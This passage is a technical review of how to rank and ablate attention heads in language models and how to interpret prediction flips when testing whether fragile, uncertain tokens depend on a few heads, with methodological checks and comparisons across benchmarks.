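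*Learned gates* replace the on-off mask with an adjustable one. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and trains these numbers to make the correct text in a dataset as probable as possible without changing the model's weights. A gate near 1 is ambiguous, since the head may be useful or may make no difference. The method therefore fits the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open under pressure to close, *interfering* if its gate stays closed under pressure to open, and *irrelevant* if its gate follows the pressure in both fits.

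On four Llama 3 models, ablating heads in the order of these scores changed the probability of the correct text as expected. But when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, many heads changed roles between runs. On a set of syntax tasks, 72.1% of the heads in the smallest model were facilitating in at least one run, and only 1.2% in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. Their explanation is that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that each run finds one of them. If so, a single run finds heads that are sufficient for the task, but the unaltered model may not depend on them. One could fit 32 gates to a single token, but the ambiguity would presumably be worse because only one prediction would constrain them.

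*Logit-contribution scores* (LOCOS), the method of Gema and colleagues, measure what a head writes and do not require removing anything. The method was built for long texts in which one short passage, the needle, contains the information that the model needs. For each position $j$ in the text, the score takes the head's contribution to the residual stream and multiplies it by $u_y$, the unembedding vector of the correct answer token $y$:

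$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\left(\alpha_j\, W_O^h v_j\right)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value vector there. The result is the amount the head adds to the answer's logit from that position, if nothing later in the model changes it. The head's score for one answer token is the sum over the needle minus the sum over the rest of the text, with the second sum scaled down to the needle's length. In an illustrative example, a needle of 12 tokens adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 positions add a total of 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the difference is about 4.5. The final score averages this difference over all the answer tokens in the trials the model answered correctly.

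Gema and colleagues tested the LOCOS ranking on 800 new trials from NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question shares few or no words with the needle. Before any ablation, the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the reference answers was 0.401. Ablating the top five heads lowered it to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to zero. Ablating up to 50 random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The best rival method favours heads that attend to the token the model then outputs, and ablating 50 heads selected this way lowered the overlap only to 0.292. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the overlap to almost zero in four of the five other models tested, and to about 0.1 in the fifth.

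One might object that this is circular, because removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it. In response, Gema and colleagues ablated the bottom-$k$ heads, those with the most negative scores, and found that this did no more damage than ablating random heads. They argue that the bottom heads contribute just as strongly to the answer's logit, but from outside the needle. This control is only partly convincing, because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit from within the needle, and removing such a head should help. A better control would ablate heads that raise the answer's logit by the same total amount from elsewhere in the text.

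For the test of fragility, the more serious limitation is that LOCOS does not account for what later layers do with a head's output. Later heads may amplify or cancel it, and an MLP may make an unrelated output relevant to the answer. About 14 layers follow the heads that Kim and colleagues ablate. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking on two models with one from a test that includes the effects of later layers. In that test, they copied one head's output from a run with the needle into a run without it. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues conclude that their top heads matter as a group and may not matter individually, so the method is a poor guide to the top one or two heads for a token. LOCOS in this form also requires the location of the relevant passage, so it could not rank heads for the closed-book questions of TriviaQA.

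The choice among these methods affects the result even when the number of heads is fixed. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), ablating the six heads ranked highest by each of three criteria reduced performance by different amounts, and no criterion was best in both groups of examples.

### One ranking per token or one for all

Kim and colleagues rank the heads separately for each token, whereas Causal Head Gating and LOCOS, as originally used, produce one ranking for a whole dataset. The two kinds of ranking suit different claims about where the fragility lies.

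A separate ranking for each token is the right way to test claim (b), that each fragile token depends on a few heads, which may differ from token to token. Averaging over tokens can hide this dependence. In the earlier example, 200 fragile tokens each depend on two heads, spread evenly over 32. Removing each token's own two heads would affect all 200 tokens. A ranking averaged over the tokens would show the 32 heads as about equally important, and removing any fixed pair would affect at most about 25 tokens.

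Testing claim (c), that the same few heads account for the fragility everywhere, requires a ranking shared across tokens. Averaging the criticality scores over one batch of tokens would give a fixed list of heads to ablate on a new batch. If ablating the shared list flips nearly as many tokens as ablating each token's own list, the evidence supports (c) for that layer; if it flips far fewer, the evidence supports only (b). Averaging would also reduce the noise in the scores, though by less than the number of tokens suggests, because all the tokens in one answer share the same 300 masks. Kim and colleagues ablate only the individual lists, so their flip rates are evidence about (b) but don't settle (c).

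The LOCOS experiments come closer to testing (c), since they use one fixed list of heads on new inputs. Gema and colleagues also tested the list from NoLiMa on two other benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, ablating the same 50 heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it must track an object through a long story. Removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The transfer was weaker outside the Qwen3 family, and on MuSiQue, ablating the heads chosen by the rival ranking reduced the accuracy of the Gemma and OLMo models more. These results are good evidence that some heads matter for retrieval across many texts. They do not establish that fragile tokens share their critical heads, because Gema and colleagues measured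 the quality of whole answers and did not separate uncertain predictions from certain ones.

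## Removing the chosen heads correctly

With a ranked list of heads for each token, the experimenter can switch off the top few and see whether the prediction flips. This takes only a line or two of code, but those lines are easy to put in the wrong place, where they remove something other than the chosen heads. The experimenter also has to decide what to replace a head's output with, and at which positions in the text.

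### Before the output projection

Each head has its own slice of the layer's joined output vector before the output projection $W_O$. The projection mixes these slices, so every entry (or channel) of the update to the residual stream can contain a contribution from every head.

Take two heads, A and B, which each output a single number, and an update with two channels. If A outputs 2 and B outputs 3, the projection might give

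$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 8 \\ 9 \end{bmatrix}$$

Head A contributes 2 to the first channel and 6 to the second, and head B contributes 6 and 3. Suppose also that nothing later in the model alters the update, and that the logit margin of "garden" over "bedroom" is the first channel minus half the second.

| Intervention | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Margin of "garden" |
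|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Set head A to zero before the projection | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Set channel 1 to zero after the projection | 0 | 9 | −4.5 |

The last row shows the result of treating the first channel of the update as "head A". Zeroing that channel removes 8 units, 6 of which came from head B, and leaves most of head A's contribution in place. It also reverses the conclusion, because it flips the prediction to "bedroom", whereas removing head A makes "garden" more secure.

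Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing piece of ablation code and measured how much it matters. Experimenters usually intervene with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the forward pass and can overwrite the values there. In the standard code for GPT-2, the attention block applies the projection before returning its result, so a hook on the block's output runs too late. The correct hook acts on the projection's input.

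Huang compared the two hooks on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads across 12 layers. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four random common words, so the right answer after "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3" is "w4". For each head, Huang measured how much each version of the ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer, averaged over 100 sequences. The two sets of 144 effects had a correlation of 0.057, so the effects measured with the wrong hook gave almost no information about those measured with the correct one. Noise in the correct measurements can't explain this, since their ranking of the heads correlated at 0.974 with the ranking from another 100 sequences.

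The two methods' lists of the five most important heads also had no head in common. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated lists of five from 144 heads would have no overlap about 84% of the time. The methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. Huang calls this comparable to the effect of the five heads that the correct method ranked highest, but their average effect was 0.412 nats, about six times as large. The near-zero correlation between the methods is more convincing. It recurred on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no overlap. Both models belong to the same family, but the error follows from how the projection works, so it should affect any transformer of this kind.

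A misplaced hook would be hard to notice in a test of fragility. If the experimenter used it for both the random masks and the final ablation, the mutual information would measure sensitivity to slices of the update, the criticality scores would rank those slices, and removing the top-ranked slices would flip the high-MI tokens. The results could look exactly as expected but provide no evidence about heads.

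The slice can also be the wrong size. Code written for models like GPT-2 small often calculates the head size by dividing the width of the residual stream by the number of heads. This works for GPT-2 small, where the width is 768 and each of the 12 heads outputs 64 numbers. In Qwen3-4B, the width is 2,560 and there are 32 heads, so the division gives 80, but each head outputs 128 numbers. An 80-entry slice would therefore cut into the wrong heads even if it were taken before the projection.

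Qwen3-4B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but compute their own queries. Zeroing a shared value vector would switch off the whole group. Kim and colleagues avoid this by masking the output of each query head separately.

### What to put in the head's place

Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model even if the head carries little information about the text. Suppose a head adds about 5 to some direction of the residual stream on every input, varying only between 4.8 and 5.2 depending on the text. A neuron in a later MLP is active whenever the total in that direction exceeds 3, which was always the case in training. Zeroing the head switches this neuron off for every input. The prediction may then change because the later layers are in a state that never occurred in training, rather than because they lack information about the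 text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a prediction. *Deletion* removes the information the component carried about this input. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or puts them into a state that no training input produced. Experimenters testing whether a prediction depends on a head want to measure the effect of deletion, so a good replacement causes as little spoofing as possible.

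In the following table, $r_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$, and $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the same dataset. $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_h(x, a)$ is its prediction when the head's output is set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart two predictions are.

| Ablation | Replacement for $r_h(x)$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Later layers treat the absence of any output as neutral |
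| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[r_h(X')]$ | The average output is neutral, even if no input produces it |
| Resample | $r_h(X')$ | Information from another input does not mislead later layers |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M_h(X', a), M(X'))]$ | The constant that does the least damage is the most neutral one |

*Mean ablation* would solve the problem in the example, because it keeps the constant 5 and removes only the variation. But it can also create unfamiliar states. If a head outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, mean ablation replaces its output with zero, which the head never produces. The mean also depends on the dataset. On BabiQA, where every answer is a room, a head's average output may still convey that a room comes next. Mean ablation would keep that information and remove only what distinguishes one question from another, which is probably what the experimenter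 wants when testing whether the model picks the right room.

*Resampling* replaces a head's output with one that the head actually produced on another text. If the head carries John's location and the other text puts him in the kitchen, the model may answer "kitchen". That change shows that the head can influence the answer, but not that the original prediction would have failed without the head's information.

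Li and Janson's *optimal ablation* replaces a head's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over a dataset. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better than the best constant. The expected damage from a resampled output is an average of the damage done by many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage done by the best one. Any damage another method does beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

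Li and Janson measured this excess by removing attention heads and MLP blocks from GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect-object task, in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this account, nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from replacing its output with zero rather than from losing the component.

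They also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on an edited version of the same text, in this case one with different names. The two texts are otherwise almost identical, so the replacement is unlikely to disrupt later layers. Zero ablation's ranking of the components was the least similar to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.590, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation would suit BabiQA, where one can change "garden" to "kitchen" in the story, but it would be difficult to use on TriviaQA, which supplies no passage to edit.

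Optimal ablation is awkward to apply to single tokens. If the experimenter fits the constant to one token, the best choice is the head's original output, which does no damage, so the constant has to come from other tokens. When several heads are removed together, their constants should also be fitted together, because the best value for one head depends on what replaces the others. Each of the 200 tokens in a group may have its own set of top heads, so optimal ablation could require up to 200 separate fits for each number of heads, whereas mean ablation requires only one average per head.

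### Does the replacement change the result?

Two checks from 2026 suggest that the choice between zero and the mean often makes little difference to accuracy. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, identified five heads, of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose removal damages performance on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Setting the five heads to zero lowered accuracy by 40.6 percentage points, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3. On a separate arithmetic benchmark, the falls were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Scores on general language benchmarks fell by one point with either method. Results on the two mathematical benchmarks had a standard deviation of four to nine points across repetitions, so the differences between zero and the mean may be due to chance.

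However, the comparison leaves out the heads for which the replacement probably matters most. Bair and colleagues had set aside some "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose removal harms many unrelated tasks. Zeroing one of these lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 37.9 points and made the model repeat itself. Another attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text marker. That marker is the same in every text, so this head presumably outputs nearly the same vector each time, like the head in the example that always adds about 5.

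The second check is broader but less specific to heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the components that matter for each of six tasks in five models, removed them, and measured the fall in accuracy on every task. They replaced the components' outputs first with zeros and then with means calculated separately for each position in the text. At their main setting, the falls under the two methods correlated at 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and removed components. At other settings, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.97. Zero ablation did not consistently cause larger falls. Relative to removing random components, removing the selected ones did slightly more damage under mean ablation. But the removed sets combine heads with whole MLP blocks, and in the two Gemma models, one of the selection methods chose MLP blocks more than 90% of the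 time. The correlation could therefore be high even if zero and mean ablation gave different results for individual heads.

These results and the finding that zero ablation inflates damage about ninefold concern different quantities, so they need not conflict. Li and Janson's ninefold figure is for the median component, which matters so little for the task that even a small amount of spoofing can exceed its real contribution. Bair and colleagues removed heads chosen for their large effects, which spoofing would inflate by a much smaller proportion. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the answer does.

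The fragility test has features of both cases, because it removes the most critical heads but does so for tokens whose margins are often small. If zeroing a head lowers the margin by 0.1 through the lost information and by another 0.5 through the lost constant, a token with a margin of 0.4 flips under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. A token with a margin of 4 flips under neither. Zero ablation could therefore widen the gap between uncertain and certain tokens even if both depend equally on the heads' information. Running both zero and mean ablation would take little compute and would show whether this happens. The tokens that flip under both would be the more credible cases of dependence on that information.

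### Rescaling the heads that remain

Removing heads reduces attention's total contribution to the layer's output. Dropout usually compensates by multiplying the surviving values by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the mask rate. This factor is about 1.18 at $p = 0.15$. When a fixed number $k$ of heads is removed from a layer of 32, the corresponding factor is $32/(32-k)$, which is 1.03 for one head, 1.33 for eight and 2 for sixteen.

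Rescaling is a poor choice for testing particular heads, because it also changes the heads the experimenter meant to leave alone. Suppose sixteen heads remain, and together they lower the margin of "garden" by 0.5. Doubling their outputs lowers it by another 0.5, and the prediction may flip because the remaining heads became stronger. Rescaling also doesn't restore what the removed heads contributed, since the heads write in different directions.

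Kim and colleagues follow the 2019 pruning studies and do not rescale in their masked passes. The loss of scale is harmless in those passes because all the random copies share it. This does not hold for the final ablation, which compares a model missing $k$ heads with the full model, and the loss of scale grows with $k$. This is another reason to read the results for eight or sixteen heads more cautiously than those for one or two.

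### One position or all of them

A head computes an output at every position in the text, so the experimenter can remove it everywhere or only where the model makes the prediction in question. The results can differ. For example, a head in the ablated layer might mark the word "garden", at that word's position, as John's latest location, and a head in a higher layer might read this mark from the last position to produce the answer. Removing the first head only at the last position leaves both the mark and the prediction unchanged, while removing it at all positions erases the mark.

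Removing a head at all positions therefore tests whether the prediction depends on it anywhere in the text, while removing it only at the final position tests whether the prediction depends on the head's output there. Removal at all positions is closer to the idea of a fragile route from the context to the answer, but it disturbs the model much more. On CoQA, where the median input has 490 tokens, it means replacing about 490 outputs per head. Removal at the final position is more precise and takes less computation. In these models a position never receives information from later ones, so the experimenter only has to recompute the final position in the layers above.

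The model predicts each token from the position of the token before it. An experimenter who removes a head at only one position therefore has to remove it at "the" to test the prediction of "garden" in "John is in the garden".

### Output or attention pattern

The experimenter can change where a head attends, rather than remove its output, by replacing its attention weights and keeping its value vectors. Li and Janson mention an earlier study that forced heads to copy from the previous token. The experimenter can also give all positions equal weight, which removes the head's selectivity but not its access to the text. If a head normally puts 90% of its weight on "garden", equal weights over 20 positions reduce this to 5%. The head's output still contains some information about "garden", so a prediction that stays the same may still depend on the head.

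Making a head attend equally to every position tests whether its choice of position matters, as opposed to the mere presence of its output. A coding error can have the same effect when the goal is to remove the head. Setting the head's attention weights to zero removes its output, but setting its scores to zero before the softmax gives every position equal weight.

Masking a head's output, as Kim and colleagues do, leaves the attention pattern in that layer unchanged but may change the patterns in later layers, where heads compute queries and keys from the altered residual stream. A flip can therefore happen because a later head attends to the wrong positions.

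### What Kim and colleagues specify

Kim and colleagues apply their random masks before the output projection, so they avoid the error Huang describes. Each mask has one bit per head and no index for position, which implies that a masked head is off throughout the prompt and the answer.

For the final ablation, they say only that they "deterministically ablate" each token's most critical heads. They do not state the replacement value, the positions or whether they rescale the other heads. Presumably they follow the same procedure as in the masked passes, but with a chosen mask instead of a random one. That would mean replacing the heads' outputs with zeros at all positions, without rescaling the other heads. The ablation would then match the ranking, which is an advantage because criticality scores from masks that cover the whole text might be a poor guide to which heads matter at the last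 position alone. Anyone repeating the experiment should still try the alternatives, since each could change the flip rates.

### Checking an implementation

The first two checks below are among the automatic tests that Huang runs before the experiment. The others follow from the points above.

1. Record the input of the output projection with and without the ablation. Only the slices of the chosen heads should differ. A change in the logits is not enough, because a misplaced hook changes them too.
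2. Take the hook off and run the model again. The output should return exactly to its original value.
3. Calculate the head's own term, $W_O^h r_h$, and check that zeroing the head lowers the layer's attention output by exactly this vector, apart from rounding.
4. Run the ablation code on all the tokens with an empty list of heads. Any flips come from rounding or from a bug, and they would also contaminate the real flip rates.
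5. For mean or optimal ablation, use the head's original output as the replacement. The logits should not change.
6. Confirm that the layers below are unaffected. If the ablation covers only one position, confirm that all earlier positions are unaffected as well.
7. Report the replacement value, the positions and any rescaling, and keep them the same for the high-MI and low-MI tokens.

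## How often predictions flip, and what a flip says about errors

When Kim and colleagues removed each token's most critical heads, the low-MI tokens hardly ever flipped. Their rate was at most 1%, or two tokens in 200, on every benchmark and for every number of heads. The high-MI tokens flipped much more often:

| Benchmark | 1 head removed | 2 heads | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
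| CoQA | 16% (12–22) | 33% (27–40) | 36% (30–43) | 43% (36–50) | 43% (36–50) |
| SQuAD | 14% (10–19) | 19% (14–25) | 19% (14–25) | 25% (20–31) | 25% (20–31) |
| BabiQA | 25% (20–31) | 32% (26–39) | 41% (34–48) | 42% (35–49) | 31% (25–38) |
| TriviaQA | 22% (17–28) | 35% (29–42) | 57% (50–64) | 63% (56–69) | 61% (54–67) |

Kim and colleagues give no error bars for these rates. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard range for a percentage, and assume that the 200 tokens are independent. Some tokens come from the same answer or story, so the true ranges are wider. If the CoQA tokens came from about 30 stories, with six or seven from each, and outcomes within a story had a correlation of 0.3, the range for eight heads on CoQA would widen from 36–50% to about 32–54%. This extra uncertainty matters when comparing neighbouring figures in the table, but it is too small to explain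 the difference between high-MI and low-MI tokens.

### How the rate grows with the number of heads

Removing only the top head, one of 32 in the layer, flips between 14% and 25% of the high-MI tokens. This is more than half the rate for removing eight heads on SQuAD and BabiQA, and a little over a third on CoQA and TriviaQA. Removing two heads flips about three-quarters as many tokens as removing eight on each grounded benchmark, and 56% as many on TriviaQA. The two-head column is the most relevant to claim (b), that each fragile token depends on a few heads. It supports the claim for a fifth to a third of the high-MI tokens, provided that removing two other heads would have flipped fewer of them.

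Removing sixteen heads instead of eight does not raise the flip rate on any benchmark. One likely reason is that the heads ranked ninth to sixteenth have little effect on the token. Another is that the rate has reached a ceiling. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of them. Where the margin was small, the disturbances lowered it about as often as they raised it (50.4% of the shifts were downward in the median case). If removing eight heads also shifts margins a long way but in no particular direction, predictions will flip about half the time when two tokens have close scores, and more often when several do. CoQA and BabiQA level off at 43% and 42%, and TriviaQA, where many names are plausible answers, reaches 63%. The plateau could therefore come from general damage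 that flips close predictions. Removing randomly chosen heads for comparison would settle this, but Kim and colleagues did not do so.

On BabiQA, the flip rate falls from 42% with eight heads removed to 31% with sixteen, or from about 84 tokens to 62. The sixteen heads include the first eight, so at least 22 predictions flipped when eight heads were removed and returned to the original token when eight more were. The two intervals in the table overlap, but both rates come from the same 200 tokens, so the comparison needs to be token by token. Ignoring clustering, the fall is statistically significant if at least ten of the 62 tokens that flipped at sixteen heads had also flipped at eight. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 26. Later layers may have compensated for the larger loss, or some of the added heads may have raised the probability of the rival token.

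At each number of heads tested, most high-MI tokens on the three grounded benchmarks keep their prediction. The share that flips for at least one number of heads could be higher, because a token can flip when four heads are removed and return to its original prediction when eight are. SQuAD has the lowest flip rate at every number of heads, although its 200 tokens are the most extreme selection. High MI means that the masked copies assign different probabilities, but nearly all of them can still rank the same token first. Removing a critical head may also make the leading token more probable.

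### Near-ties and hidden losses

A flip records whether the leading token has changed, not how much of its lead it has lost. In the following invented cases, "garden" competes only with "bedroom":

| Lead of "garden" before and after ablation | Change in margin | Probability before and after | Change in log-probability | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 → 0.2 | −3.8 | 0.982 → 0.550 | −0.58 | No |
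| 0.1 → −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.525 → 0.475 | −0.10 | Yes |
| 8.0 → 4.2 | −3.8 | 0.9997 → 0.985 | −0.015 | No |

In the first case, the model loses nearly all its confidence but the prediction stays the same. In the second, a change about a twentieth as large flips the prediction. In the third, which resembles a low-MI token, the prediction's lead shrinks by as much as in the first, but its probability barely moves.

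The difference in flip rates between high-MI and low-MI tokens is therefore hard to interpret. Felicio derives an approximation for small disturbances that push the margin up or down equally often:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

Here $\Delta g$ is the change in a token's margin, and $\rho(0)$ is the density of tokens with a margin close to zero. A group of tokens can have a high flip rate because it contains many near-ties or because the disturbance shifts its margins a long way. The same two causes apply to removing critical heads, but the formula won't give exact numbers because the removal is not a small random disturbance.

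Near-ties could account for much of the contrast. A low-MI prediction with a probability above 99% leads by at least 4.6 in logits, so flipping it takes about nine times as large a shift as flipping one with a lead of 0.5. Ablating the heads could therefore shift the margins equally in both groups and still produce very different flip rates.

Felicio also proves a limit that holds for disturbances of any size. A prediction can flip only if the total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. This is because the old top token's loss and the new top token's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. For a split of 0.55 to 0.45, moving 0.05 is enough, but if the top token has a probability of 0.99, at least 0.49 has to move.

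Almost any disturbance can flip a prediction when tokens tie exactly for first place. Many models run in a 16-bit number format in which logits fall on a coarse grid, and Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of generation steps, with a range from 0.15% to 6.21%. At that median rate, the 2,780 tokens generated on CoQA would include about 32 ties, most of them probably in the high-MI group. Anyone repeating the test should count the ties or compute the final scores in a more precise format.

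Reporting the change in margin alongside the flips would show how much of the contrast in flip rates comes from near-ties. For each token, the margin is the original leader's logit minus the highest rival logit, measured before and after the ablation. A prediction flips when its margin falls below zero. The ablated runs already produce the logits needed for this measure. If removing the critical heads shifted the margins of high-MI tokens much further than those of low-MI tokens, that would suggest that high-MI tokens depend more on those heads. If the shifts were similar, the flip rates would mostly reflect how small the margins were before the ablation.

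Methodological work on activation patching, in which experimenters replace internal values to see how the output changes, supports this choice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures based on logit differences for exploratory work, because a yes-or-no measure can miss a component that contributes to the output but not enough to cross the threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the average fall in logit difference, rather than the share of flipped predictions, as its main measure. The 2024 paper does accept yes-or-no measures for confirming a finding, and a flip rate gives users a concrete measure of how often the text would change.

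Continuous measures can also disagree. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested where in a prompt GPT-2 XL's recall of facts depends on the MLP layers. With one way of corrupting the prompt, a ratio measuring how strongly the subject's last token stands out was 4.33 using probability but 1.22 using logit difference. In the fragility test, log-probability would understate the effect on low-MI tokens, as in the third case of the table, so the margin is better for comparing the groups.

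### Are fragile answers wrong more often?

A changed prediction need not be a worse one. Felicio describes two compressed versions of the model Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of tokens on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses "flips" more narrowly, for answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Replacing one wrong answer with another is not a flip by that definition, but Kim and colleagues count every change of token. Some of the flips they count may be corrections. In one BabiQA example, the model confidently answers "bedroom", while a minority of its masked copies give the correct answer, "garden".

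Kim and colleagues do not report whether the tokens that flipped under ablation belonged to wrong answers. Their evidence about errors comes from a fragility score for whole answers, which is the average MI of an answer's tokens. Each token's MI is first reduced where the masked copies favour words of similar meaning. They compare the score with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the whole answer. They judge correctness by automatically checking whether the answer agrees with the reference.

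The answers were divided at the median confidence and at the median fragility. On BabiQA, confident answers were wrong 31% of the time when fragility was high and 10% of the time when it was low. That difference was 21 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 29), compared with 12 points (4 to 21) on CoQA.

Low fragility does not guarantee a correct answer. Kim and colleagues report an error rate of 16.0% for the confident half on BabiQA. If that figure describes the same answers, about three in ten confident answers were fragile, and these accounted for a little over half of the confident errors. The remaining errors, roughly 45%, were on answers where the model's masked copies mostly agreed.

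A system could use the score to decide which confident answers to withhold. When Kim and colleagues discarded the more fragile half of the confident answers, the error rate among the rest fell from 16.0% to 5.6% on BabiQA and from 13.6% to 7.2% on CoQA. Discarding the same number by entropy reduced it only to 9.2% and 10.8%. The method brought no such gain on SQuAD with the same model.

These comparisons don't show whether fragility adds information beyond confidence and entropy, because even among confident answers, the fragile ones may be less confident. Kim and colleagues therefore predicted each answer's fragility from its confidence and entropy and kept the residual, which is the difference between actual and predicted fragility. They then used AUROC to measure how well the residual separated wrong answers from correct ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer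 has a higher residual than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | AUROC of the residual, Qwen3-4B | AUROC of the residual, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 0.589 (0.547–0.627) | 0.603 (0.558–0.641) |
| CoQA | 0.549 (0.501–0.595) | 0.517 (0.472–0.560) |
| SQuAD | 0.550 (0.516–0.584) | 0.543 (0.504–0.586) |
| TriviaQA | 0.495 (0.465–0.524) | 0.511 (0.475–0.547) |

In five of the six grounded combinations, the residual scores between 0.54 and 0.60 and the interval excludes chance. However, only BabiQA, an artificial task with one-word answers, gives a clear result on both models. When Kim and colleagues repeated the SQuAD test on Qwen3-4B with new random masks, the score was 0.501 (0.466–0.535). Two of the other intervals only just exclude chance, starting at 0.501 and 0.504. Adding the fragility score to confidence and entropy never raised the AUROC for detecting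 errors by more than 0.020.

Among confident predictions, Kim and colleagues also found no reliable difference in error between fragile and robust single tokens, and they describe the link between fragility and error as a property of whole answers. The labels may partly explain the lack of a difference, because they mark every token in a wrong answer as wrong, even harmless ones. The ablation test works on single tokens, so the results on errors can't be applied directly to the flips.

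*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference in sensitivity to noise between items that models got right with confidence and items they got wrong with too much confidence. The experiment added small random noise to the hidden states, the vectors passed between layers, in three open-weight models, though the test was small. The result counts against the general idea that confident errors are easy to disturb. Both this finding and the one from head masking could be correct, because noise disturbs everything the vectors carry, while head masks disturb only what attention contributes.

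### Grounded and parametric questions

Kim and colleagues think the flips confirm that the fragility is located in attention heads. They had also predicted that the uncertainty signal would work for grounded questions but fail for parametric ones, because attention brings in information from a supplied text while the model stores its own knowledge elsewhere.

TriviaQA, the parametric benchmark, complicates this picture because its flip rates are not low. With two heads removed, 35% of its predictions flip, the highest rate of the four benchmarks but too close to CoQA's 33% to mean much. With four heads removed, 57% flip, well above the next highest rate of 41%. Confident but fragile answers were also wrong 28 percentage points more often than confident robust ones. Yet the residual is at chance on both models, so fragility adds nothing to confidence and entropy as a predictor of errors. TriviaQA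 predictions depend heavily on the removed heads, but wrong answers are no more likely to do so than equally uncertain correct ones.

To explain this, Kim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that MLP layers store factual knowledge and attention heads extract it. Removing heads interrupts the extraction whether the stored knowledge is strong or weak. But in a grounded question, a wrong answer may occur because the heads themselves failed, such as by copying the wrong location from the story.

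There is other evidence that recall needs attention heads. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtiba and colleagues (2025) identified two sets of 100 heads in each of three instruction-tuned models. "In-context" heads contribute most when the answer comes from a supplied text, and "parametric" heads when it comes from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the parametric heads sharply reduced closed-book accuracy, while removing random heads had almost no effect. They chose the heads on a different dataset, and the result also held on TriviaQA. Removing in-context heads also reduced closed-book accuracy somewhat, probably because these heads help the model interpret the question.

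The MLP half of the explanation is less certain for the models used here. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) blocked the output of attention or MLP layers, five layers at a time, and checked whether the model still produced words related to the subject of a factual prompt. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, blocking the early MLP layers reduced these words the most. In Qwen2.5 models, blocking the early attention layers also caused a large drop.

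In a second test on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Choe and colleagues fed one module corrupted input while leaving the rest of the recall process intact. This removed 83.55% of the measured effect when applied to the most important MLP layers, but only 8.25% when applied to the most important attention layers. They argue that the method fails to suppress attention properly, because information can take other routes through the heads. Either way, the attention effect they found is in the early layers, while Kim and colleagues removed heads about 60% of the way up a Qwen3 model. Choe and colleagues' finding makes it harder to assume that MLPs only store information and heads only retrieve it, though it doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' account.

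The TriviaQA result also has a simpler possible explanation that does not depend on where knowledge is stored. Many names are plausible at its high-MI tokens, so the top name may often lead several others by only a small margin, and a moderate disturbance could easily flip the prediction. Confidence and entropy already reflect these small margins, so the residual would add nothing. Measuring the margins of the flipped tokens would test this explanation.

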